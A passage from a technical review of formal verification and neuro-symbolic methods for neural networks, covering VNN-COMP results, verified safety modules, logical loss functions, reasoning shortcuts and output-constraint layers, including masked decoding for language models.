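Since 2020 researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, and α,β-CROWN came first. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced a seventh competition for July 2026. The 2025 problem sets included these:

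| Problem set | Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision advice | 13,000 | 5 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
| ViT | Image classification | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 |

Verifiers also check properties other than robustness. For the aircraft component, some properties require the estimated life to only rise or only fall as a reading increases. For a network that plans power flows, the verifier has to show that the plans never breach the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance.

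VGGNet16's 138 million parameters don't show how large a network verifiers can generally handle. The tools can't necessarily solve every problem set that is included, and some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. The ViT set better shows how hard it is to verify transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its designers cut their networks to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another to make verification manageable. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The tools have 100 seconds per image to check whether the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

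A wrong proof is worse than no proof, so Kaulen and colleagues give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. However, nobody knows most of the correct answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample that works when the organisers run the network on it. A false proof is not penalised if every tool misses the same counterexample. One problem set, SoundnessBench, tests the verifiers themselves.

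Some competing tools are not presented as sound. SobolBox, which came last, samples inputs and searches around the most extreme results. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, although its developer describes such answers as unsound. Another tool, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Even methods that are sound on paper can be unsound in practice, because many proofs treat a network's values as real numbers while computers round them to between 4 and 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues cite evidence that this mismatch has made verifiers unsound. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it accounts for rounding.

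Even by a generous estimate of what verifiers can handle, language models are far too large to verify. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, has about 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the transformers in the ViT set.

### A small network after a large one

Corsi and colleagues try to avoid the size problem by verifying only the part of a robot's network that chooses the action. In their system, FEARL, a large controller reads camera images and instructions such as "go to the red circle", and outputs a short list of numbers, z, each limited to between −1 and 1. In one version, the controller contains a pretrained model of about 256 million parameters. A small safety module takes z and readings from safety sensors, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner, and picks the final action. The module has two layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,000 parameters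 in the indoor navigation task.

The specification concerns only the safety module. For example, if the rays pointing ahead all measure 0.2 metres or less, the module must not choose "forward". This must hold for every possible z, even if the controller has misread the image or hallucinated an object. The robot moves at most about 6 centimetres per step, which gives it some room to react.

The safety module does not follow the rule on every input, so Corsi and colleagues divide its input space into boxes and certify those where it does. Outside the certified boxes, a shield checks the robot's actions and replaces unsafe ones. The researchers certified 99.4% of the space in a simple two-dimensional game, 78.9% and 91.2% in two versions of indoor navigation, and 82.7% in outdoor navigation. The longest computation took just under an hour.

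The tool judges boxes from samples of points, so its certification is probabilistic. It aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks the rule. It is therefore not a sound verifier, and its errors matter because the shield is off in certified regions.

Half a percent of the volume may also be a much larger share of the inputs the robot encounters. Corsi and colleagues bound the violation rate by multiplying three quantities: the 0.5% error, the certified volume, and the greatest density with which the robot visits any part of the input space, compared with visiting all of it evenly. One indoor version has 12 numbers in z. If each number used only half its range in practice, the robot's inputs would fall in 1/4,096 of the space, and that density would be at least 4,096. The bound would then exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. The robot might still be very safe,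 but the evidence for that would have to come from the trials.

In simulation, the shielded robots had no violations in any environment. Without the shield, the navigation policies had violations in 1.3% to 2.7% of episodes. The shield lowered task success by about two percentage points in two of the navigation tasks. In the version with the pretrained model, it lowered success from 80.1% to 68.2%, even though it replaced only 1.13% of actions.

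In 18 runs on a physical robot, the system never collided and completed 61.1% of the runs. With the shield off, it completed the same share but collided in 27.8%. Eighteen runs without a collision are encouraging, but on their own they are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

The proof also takes the sensor readings as given. When a laser ray returns no valid reading, the robot's software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. An object that returned no signal would therefore look like open space, and the robot could drive into it without breaking the verified rule.

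FEARL shows that a large, unverified network can be part of a system whose final decisions are open to analysis. But it changes what developers must verify without verifying the foundation model itself. It also works only for rules that a few sensor readings can express. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule against placing a glass cup near the edge of a table, which a robot can't check from distances alone.

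### Stopping at a stop sign

More computing power wouldn't solve the glass cup problem, because P itself is missing. Xie and colleagues explain this with a network that steers a car from camera images and must slow down when a stop sign appears. To write P over pixels, someone would have to describe every arrangement of pixel values that shows a stop sign, at every angle, distance and light level. Anyone who could write that description could use it as a sign detector and wouldn't need machine learning.

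They propose putting a second network inside the specification. If f is the steering network and g is a network trained only to recognise stop signs, the rule becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, or NESAL, lets a specification contain several networks in this way. A translator writes every unit of both networks as a logical formula. For a ReLU with weighted sum Y and output X, the formula is "if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0, and if Y > 0 then X = Y". The translator then adds the negation of the rule, and a solver searches for values that satisfy all the formulas together. Such values would describe an image that g labels a stop sign but for which f does not brake. Xie and colleagues built this on Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing its core.

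Their tests used very small networks. The traffic-sign networks read 16-by-16-pixel images and had at most three hidden layers of 35 units. One property required a network that sorts images into 43 kinds of sign to agree with a specialist network whenever the specialist detected its own kind. The researchers tested this property for ten of the 43 kinds, and the verifier proved it for all the traffic-sign networks. For handwritten digits, the verifier found counterexamples to every property tested, except in one case where it ran out of time. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they suspect the traffic-sign networks passed because of the images' low resolution.

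If the proof succeeds, the steering network f can fail to brake only for stop signs that the detector g misses. If g misses one real sign in a thousand, then f ignores at most one in a thousand of the same signs. The proof therefore lets engineers test a simple detector instead of a complicated steering network. That testing is still necessary, because a detector that never reported a stop sign would satisfy the rule trivially. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design. Otherwise both networks may miss the same unusual signs, and the proof would not cover those failures.

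More simply, a car could run g alongside the steering network and brake whenever g detects a stop sign. This would enforce the same rule without any proof, and a detector small enough to verify is usually small enough to run. The proof is more useful when the check has to happen before release. For instance, Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish reference networks that manufacturers' systems must satisfy.

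A second network can also restrict a proof to realistic images. In another test, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and tends to reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. They required the property to hold only where the reproduction was close to the original. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas without the autoencoder many were random noise. This makes counterexamples more useful for debugging, but the proof doesn't cover realistic images that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

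*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists the specification of perception components as an open problem. It suggests formally describing the objects in a scene and their relations, and writing specifications that a component has to meet only with some probability.

### From the network to the whole car

Proving a property of the inputs and outputs of a car's controller doesn't show that the car will stay on the road, because that also depends on how the car moves in response and what the controller sees next. Sasaki (2026) notes that VNN-COMP deals with networks on their own, while a separate competition covers networks in a control loop.

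Vehicle, the specification language of Daggitt and colleagues, connects the two kinds of proof. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A small network reads the car's current and previous sideways positions and sets the change in its sideways speed. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

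The proof has three parts:

1. Any controller that keeps a certain rule will keep the car on the road. This part uses ordinary mathematics about the car, and a person proves it with Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs.
2. If a network satisfies a condition on its raw inputs and outputs, the controller built from it keeps that rule.
3. The trained network satisfies the condition. Marabou checks this.

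The controller's rule applies when the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 metres of the centre. If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, its next position will be twice the current reading minus the previous one. The controller's correction must bring that predicted position to within 1.25 metres of the centre.

The second part is harder than it looks because software rescales positions from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before the network receives them. Half of the rule then becomes a search for inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625 for which 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75, where x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings and y₀ is the correction. An expert in car control could not easily tell whether that was the right condition. Daggitt and colleagues call this disconnect the embedding gap. Developers often deal with it by writing the specification three times, once each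 for training, the verifier and the proof about the system, and trusting that the versions agree.

In Vehicle, users write the property once, in metres. The compiler produces the queries for Marabou and converts any counterexample back into metres. It also produces Agda code, so that the result about the network can be used to complete the proof about the car. It isn't practical to represent a large network in Agda, and the largest network anyone has verified entirely inside a proof assistant has a few hundred units. Agda instead relies on Vehicle's report that Marabou succeeded. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so that retraining the network invalidates the proof.

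The final theorem therefore depends on Marabou and parts of Vehicle being correct. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for Marabou, but not for Agda. They hope to replace trust in the verifier with certificates that Agda can check. For verification, Vehicle also accepts only specifications that Marabou can handle, which excludes rules that multiply two unknown quantities. Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language, where nobody has a clear definition of correct behaviour. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy example, and suggest designing larger systems so that the safety-critical properties remain verifiable while the networks optimise for everything else.

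Networks also often fail to learn the required property from data alone, in which case the verifier only returns counterexamples. Vehicle therefore compiles the same specification into a loss function, which measures how far the network is from satisfying it. Training the network to reduce this loss makes it more likely to satisfy the specification but doesn't guarantee it, so Marabou still has to check the result.

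## Using logical rules during training

Turning a rule into a loss, as Vehicle does, is difficult because an output either satisfies the rule or breaks it, but training needs a number that changes smoothly as the weights change. Researchers have found several ways around this difficulty.

### From a rule to a loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, get a smooth number by using the probabilities that a network outputs. Suppose a network gives one statement a probability of 0.8 and another a probability of 0.3, and the rule requires exactly one of them to be true. If we treat the statements as independent, there are two ways to satisfy the rule:

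- The first is true and the second is false: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- The first is false and the second is true: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.62. The semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so here it is −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. In general, the loss is −ln Σ P(x), where the sum runs over every combination x of true and false statements that satisfies the rule. The loss is zero when the rule holds with probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Developers multiply the loss by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss.

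In the example, raising the first probability by 0.01 increases the probability that the rule holds by 0.004, and lowering the second by 0.01 increases it by 0.006. Training on this loss therefore pushes the network towards the answer it already favoured. The rule contains no information about which statement is true, so the network still needs some labelled examples.

A logical rule can make unlabelled data useful. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference, because the network already satisfied it.

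They then tried harder rules. One network had to find the shortest path across a small grid, and its output had to form a valid path. Another had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi, and its output had to be a valid ranking.

| Task | Semantic loss | Test outputs that satisfy the rule | Test outputs that are entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | No | 7.0% | 5.6% |
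| Shortest path | Yes | 69.9% | 28.5% |
| Sushi ranking | No | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Sushi ranking | Yes | 55.3% | 13.6% |

The improvement is large, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Xu and colleagues deliberately used simple networks and difficult rules, so these rates don't show what a larger network would achieve.

### Degrees of truth

Another approach is fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) presents a software library that builds logical rules out of smooth functions. A network gives each basic statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. By default, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Training adjusts the network to raise the degree of truth of the whole rule.

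The result can depend on the rule's wording. We can write "exactly one of a and b" as "a or b, and not both". If a is true to degree 0.8 and b to degree 0.3, this gives 0.86 × 0.76 ≈ 0.65. Writing it as "a and not b, or b and not a" gives about 0.59. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic, and semantic loss treats them identically. When Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy logic on their digit rule, one wording scored 1 whatever the network did, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither helped training.

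Fuzzy logic can also give a perfect score to outputs that favour no option over another. In another common version, "a or b" is a + b, capped at 1, and "a and b" is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. If a and b are both 0.5, "a or b" is fully true and "a and b" is fully false, so "exactly one of a and b" is fully true.

Rules about every case need an average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula. If u₁ to uₙ are the degrees of truth in n cases, "for every case" has the degree

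1 − [((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to the worst cases. Suppose an airline agent follows the flown-flight rule fully in 99 cases and breaks it completely in one. The rule scores 0.99 if p is 1, and 0.90 if p is 2. Both scores may look good, even though the agent has made a forbidden cancellation.

### Programs that reason with probabilities

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extended a logic programming language so that neural networks can supply the probabilities of some facts. The standard example is adding two handwritten digits. The programmer writes the rule for addition, and the network estimates which digit each image shows. The training data give only the sum for each pair of images, so nobody has to label the digits.

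Suppose the correct sum is 1. The network gives the first image a 0.6 chance of being a 0 and a 0.4 chance of being a 1, and gives the second image chances of 0.3 and 0.7. The digits are 0 and 1 with probability 0.42, or 1 and 0 with probability 0.12, so the program gives the sum 1 a probability of 0.54. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability.

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) explains that semantic loss works with a fixed list of true-or-false statements, whereas DeepProbLog also accepts general rules about objects and their relations. Both methods have to add up the probabilities of every combination that satisfies the rules. Two digits have 100 combinations, five digits have 100,000, and 21 true-or-false statements have about two million. The general problem is #P-complete, and computer scientists believe it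 is harder than verifying a network, which is NP-complete. A single counterexample settles a verification question, whereas adding up the probabilities requires the program to account for every solution.

Developers reduce the computation needed by compiling the rules into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) describes how the program fills the circuit with the network's probabilities, then works backwards through it to calculate how the network should change. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation for "exactly one of n" from about n² steps to about n. But Marra and colleagues point out that the circuit grows exponentially for some rules. They describe methods that need less computation, which either sample the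 combinations or calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability and stop once the two are close enough.

The symbolic part doesn't have to be differentiable. In abductive learning, a program finds the concepts that would give the right answer and are closest to the network's guesses, and the network then trains on those concepts as labels. For instance, if the network reads two images of digits as 4 and 4 but the correct sum is 9, the program might change one 4 to a 5.

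### What the rule does after training

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that these methods differ in what happens once training ends. With semantic loss, the network then answers without using the rule. If the average loss on the training examples is 0.01, the network satisfies the rule on those examples with an average probability of at least 99% (e⁻⁰·⁰¹ ≈ 0.99). This bound doesn't cover other inputs, on which the network might break the rule even if its training loss is exactly zero.

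DeepProbLog still applies its rules to new inputs and gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts them, so its answers follow the rules. Logic Tensor Networks also use the rules to choose an answer, but they first pick the most likely concepts, and if those contradict the rules, the output can too. Logic Tensor Networks often take less compute to train because they don't add up every combination, but training is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

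### Right answers from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog guarantees that its answer follows from the digits the network predicts, but not that those digits match the images. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a network gets the right answers and satisfies the rules even though its symbols have the wrong meanings.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain only images and the correct action. If the network labels every pedestrian as a red light, the car will still stop every time it should. Suppose someone then reuses this network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the rules allow the ambulance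 to keep going.

The original car would have a problem too, because its explanation for stopping would be false. Anyone who used the network's "pedestrian" output in a formal proof, as Xie and colleagues did with their stop-sign detector, would prove something about the wrong objects. Their detector is less likely to have this problem because it learned from labelled signs.

Marra and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a network receives three images of digits and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 satisfies this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0. More images wouldn't help, since the same solution works for all of them.

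Marconato, Vergari and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts by counting the mappings from true concepts to reported concepts that keep every training answer correct. In the driving example, a pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four situations. The car may drive only when both are absent, so the network must report that situation correctly. It can report each of the other three as any of the three that require stopping, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. All 27 give the same training loss, but only one reports every situation correctly.

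*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The stopping rule treats pedestrians and red lights the same way, so a network cannot learn the difference between them from the rule alone. Developers could look for such symmetries before training a network.

### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks to add two digits on data covering every possible pair. They collected 30 nearly optimal models for each method and checked whether the reported digits were right. Shortcuts affected 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those trained with semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks. When they changed the design so that the network had to interpret each digit separately, none of the models had a shortcut.

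This fix suits digits because each has its own image. A pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same camera frame, so it is harder to make a network interpret them separately.

Separate interpretation also failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The networks could then exchange the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models scored 85 to 99 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. Several remedies helped, though mostly in combination:

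| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for some digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Pressure to use all digits equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Both of these | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus redrawing the image from the reported digit | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Training on a second task can work even better. In another digit experiment, models that learned only to add scored close to zero on the digits, while models that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8. This makes sense because a sum of 4 could come from 1 and 3 or from 2 and 2, but only 1 and 3 also have a product of 3. In a real application, finding a second task that separates the concepts is difficult.

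The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the concepts. Every output followed the rules, including the rule that a car can't stop and move forward at once, so checking compliance did not reveal that the concepts were poor. Labelling the concepts raised their score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network that learned the concepts entirely from labels scored only 60.3 on them, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images and poor labels rather than from shortcuts.

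The most dependable remedies give the network more information about what its symbols mean. This makes the methods somewhat less appealing, since they were meant to replace expensive labels with rules. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues say that finding an effective remedy that doesn't need many labels is an open problem. Marra and colleagues mention taking the concepts from large pretrained models, which have already learned from images and text what a pedestrian looks like. I expect this would prevent the crudest shortcuts, but the system would inherit any mistakes in the pretrained model's concepts.

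### DARPA's bet on combining the two

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme is based on the idea that neither learning nor symbolic reasoning is enough alone. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems are opaque and fragile and need unsustainable amounts of data and computing. Systems built from explicit rules can be analysed, but they cope badly with the uncertainty of the real world. The call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), gives the example of Cyc, a database that has tens of millions of hand-written rules but is still inadequate for many real tasks.

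The call also explains why DARPA wasn't satisfied with monitors and backup controllers. These can keep a vehicle safe, but if the learned component fails often, the backup takes over too often for the vehicle to finish its mission. Retraining the component may not remove the fault.

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to adversarial attacks and to the kinds of change that are normal in its domain.
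- An assurance framework brings together different kinds of evidence about its safety and risks.
- Its behaviour is predictable with respect to a specification and models of "fitness".

This is broader than a guarantee, because a system could qualify partly on test evidence. The call includes formal analysis, but on the assumption that teams won't be able to analyse everything a system might do. Teams should therefore identify the regions where they can give assurance and estimate the risk elsewhere, much as Corsi and colleagues certified parts of a robot's input space.

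The main test task is a reconnaissance mission in a crowded city. A person marks an area, and an autonomous vehicle has to explore it safely, identify friendly, hostile and neutral parties, and map safe routes. DARPA planned to begin in simulated game environments and finish with live exercises. In the first phase, one experiment tests whether the vehicle manoeuvres safely when its perception is assumed to be perfect. A good result would not rule out reasoning shortcuts, because those are errors of perception.

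DARPA set targets of a tenfold improvement over existing baselines and a performance drop of less than 5% when testers changed a scene, for example by altering how people and vehicles move.

According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), eight organisations, including the University of California, Los Angeles, Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International, would develop the algorithms. Four of the eight would also work on assurance: SRI, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace. Systems & Technology Research would build the test applications, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results.

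SRI has a $5.4 million share of the work in DARPA's ANSR programme and is developing TrinityNS, a framework that combines large pretrained models with logic programming. Neither DARPA's programme web page, *ANSR*, nor SRI's description of its share, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, reports any results. Without published scores, we can't tell whether such systems come close to DARPA's targets.

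### Are these models more robust?

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea on a smaller scale in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They compared ordinary networks with models built in Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog that saves computing time by considering only the k most likely ways to reach each answer. Both kinds of model processed images or sound with the same type of network. The ordinary model then used more neural layers to reach an answer, while the Scallop model used a symbolic program.

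The researchers attacked each model with tiny changes to its input, chosen with full knowledge of how the model worked. The table shows the results for k = 3, with the loss given as a share of each model's original accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, Scallop | Lost under attack, neural | Lost under attack, Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
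| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Count the 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5% | 98.1% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Recognise objects in photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Decide whether a line joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |

Scallop did best on the arithmetic tasks, where the programmer could write down the exact operation and the ordinary network had to learn it. The figures for adding five digits exaggerate the difference in robustness, because the ordinary network had barely learned the task. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer comparison, because both models were about equally accurate before the attack. The ordinary network lost more than three times as much accuracy under attack as the Scallop model did.

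On the other tasks, the symbolic program helped little or not at all. For photographs, the researchers had the network predict 11 concepts and used a knowledge base to infer the object from them. Some concepts, such as whether an aeroplane has wheels, aren't always visible in the picture. For leaves and spoken words, the Scallop models were more vulnerable than the ordinary ones.

The results for small datasets were also mixed. With 5% of the training data, the Scallop model added three digits correctly 91.7% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary network. On photographs, the ordinary network did better, with 41.1% compared with 30.1% for Scallop.

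In the task with two dots, the Scallop models had learned a shortcut. They were supposed to output the positions of the dots and lines, which the program would then use to work out whether the dots were connected. Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs and found that the models gave their answer by switching a single dot on or off, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. The symbols made this easy to discover, an advantage over an ordinary network.

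Richards and colleagues connect the shortcut to the models' almost total failure under attack. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task. The leaf and speech models, in which the researchers didn't report shortcuts, also lost more accuracy than their neural counterparts.

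## Outputs that are unable to break a rule

After Xu and colleagues trained a network to follow a rule about valid paths, 30% of its paths still broke the rule. Developers can prevent such failures by building the rule into the last step of the computation, so that the network can't produce a forbidden output whatever its weights are. This step is an extra layer in a network with a fixed set of outputs. A language model writes text piece by piece, so the step is a filter on each piece.

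### Moving an output to the nearest allowed one

A projection layer takes the network's raw output and returns the closest allowed output. Suppose a network sets the output of two power stations to 70 and 50 megawatts, but the line they share can carry only 100. The layer returns 60 and 40, the closest pair within the limit. If the raw output already meets the limit, the layer does not change it.

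*Pinet* (2025) describes a projection layer that developers can attach to any network. The allowed set can depend on the input, so the line's limit could be lower on a hot day. But the set has to be convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two allowed points is also allowed. Limits and totals meet this condition, but "pass the obstacle on the left or on the right" does not, because a route halfway between two safe ones would hit the obstacle. For all but the simplest sets, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem for every input.

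The Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) can handle such either/or rules. It accepts linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026, *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*). It sets one number at a time, works out which intervals the rules still permit, and moves a forbidden value to the edge of the nearest permitted interval. A program has to prepare the rules before training, and in the paper's tests this preparation ran out of time on all but the simpler sets of rules.

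*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) uses projection for choices between categories. Its layer adjusts the network's probabilities just enough to put an allowed option first. For example, if the network gives red 0.5, yellow 0.3 and blue 0.2, but the rule permits only yellow, the layer returns 0.395, 0.405 and 0.2. The guarantee covers only the top choice. A program that picked a colour at random according to these probabilities would break the rule almost 60% of the time.

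### Correcting labels in order

CCN+, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, corrects a network's true-or-false labels using the network's score for each label and a set of requirements in propositional logic. The requirements can combine the labels in any way using "and", "or" and "not". CCN+ extends the system in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), which put a constraint module on top of an ordinary network and trained the two together.

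Before training, a program puts the labels in order and turns each requirement into a rule that determines a later label from earlier ones. It also adds any rules that follow from combining these. Suppose the order is "pedestrian", "traffic light", "person". If a pedestrian is always a person and a traffic light never is, then a pedestrian is never a traffic light. Without this extra rule, the layer could accept both "pedestrian" and "traffic light" for the same object, and then have no permitted value left for "person". At run time, the layer goes through the labels in order and changes any that break a rule.

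The order in which CCN+ takes the labels can change its output. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), a software package for adding such layers, gives the example of a camera network with the labels "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green", where a traffic light must have exactly one of the colours. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.2, and a label counts as true above 0.5. The network has then reported a traffic light with no colour. If CCN+ takes the labels in that order, it leaves red and yellow off, since no rule yet requires either, and then has to turn green on. The output now meets every requirement, but it reports a green light even though the network's score for red was more than twice its score for green. With the colours in the opposite order, the layer would report red.

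### Giving probability only to valid combinations

The semantic probabilistic layer of Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, considers all the labels together. It takes the network's internal features and a logical formula, and computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is the probability of the label combination y before the rule applies, c is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the sum of q · c over all combinations. Forbidden combinations get exactly zero probability, and the valid ones keep their relative odds.

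If we treat the four labels in the traffic-light example as independent, the probability of a light that is only red is 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.308. The probability is 0.094 for only green and 0.020 for only yellow. The combinations without a traffic light are all valid, because the requirements apply only to traffic lights, and their probabilities add up to 0.1. Z is therefore about 0.522, and dividing by it gives red 59% and green 18%. The layer can also learn that some labels tend to occur together, which makes q more accurate than this calculation.

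The formula can be any propositional logic statement about the labels, and it can also refer to discrete inputs. For example, a path-finding layer can require the path to use only roads on the input map. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025) extends the approach to rules that mix logical statements with continuous quantities.

The layer uses the same kind of circuit as DeepProbLog, so it also becomes impractical for rules whose circuits are too large. When Konathala and colleagues tested path-finding on 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft, the existing methods with an exact guarantee ran out of time. The approximate methods finished, but fewer than 7% of their paths were valid. CASPER's paths were always valid. On Sudoku, it got 66% of boards right, and the other third or so satisfied the rules it was given but were wrong. The best rival that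 could handle the problem got 25% right.

### What correction does to accuracy

Stoian and colleagues report that training with these layers improves accuracy as well as compliance. On a driving dataset with 243 requirements, average precision rose from 0.288 to 0.303. On a set of gene-function prediction tasks, it rose from 0.225 to 0.241.

Buleshnyi and colleagues, who did not develop the layers, found less benefit. They generated artificial problems with 15 true-or-false labels and compared an ordinary network with three alternatives. The first added CCN+. The second used a solver to find the valid combination that changed the fewest labels. The third was a sequential model, which predicts each label using the ones before it and learns from examples without access to the rules.

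| Clauses per label | Outputs that break the rules, ordinary network | Accuracy change, CCN+ | Accuracy change, solver | Accuracy change, sequential | Outputs that break the rules, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% | 0.0% |

The changes for CCN+ are too small to distinguish from zero. For numerical outputs, DRL made predictions less accurate than the ordinary network's, while the solver made them slightly more accurate. The difference is probably because DRL corrects one variable at a time, so an early choice can force worse ones later. The solver's advantage shrank as training data increased, from about 5% with 80 examples to 1.7% with 16,000.

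The sequential model's result supports the objection that a good enough network can learn to follow rules without enforcement. It was the most accurate model and broke few rules or none. But with two clauses per label, where the ordinary network was least accurate, 1.1% of the sequential model's outputs still broke the rules. With four clauses per label, it broke no rules on the test examples, but that doesn't guarantee it would break none on others. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest running the solver on its outputs, which would add that guarantee and change very few answers.

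### Masking a language model's next token

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token. Constrained decoding adds a parser, a program that reads the text so far and finds which tokens could still lead to a valid string. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, a step called masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Agent-C applies this idea to tool calls.

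Many developers use masking to make a model answer in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. If the schema allows only "original payment" and "gift card" as the refund method, the model can't write "PayPal" there, even for the customer who wanted the refund sent to PayPal. The schema should also include a way to decline, because otherwise a model that would have refused the refund has to approve one.

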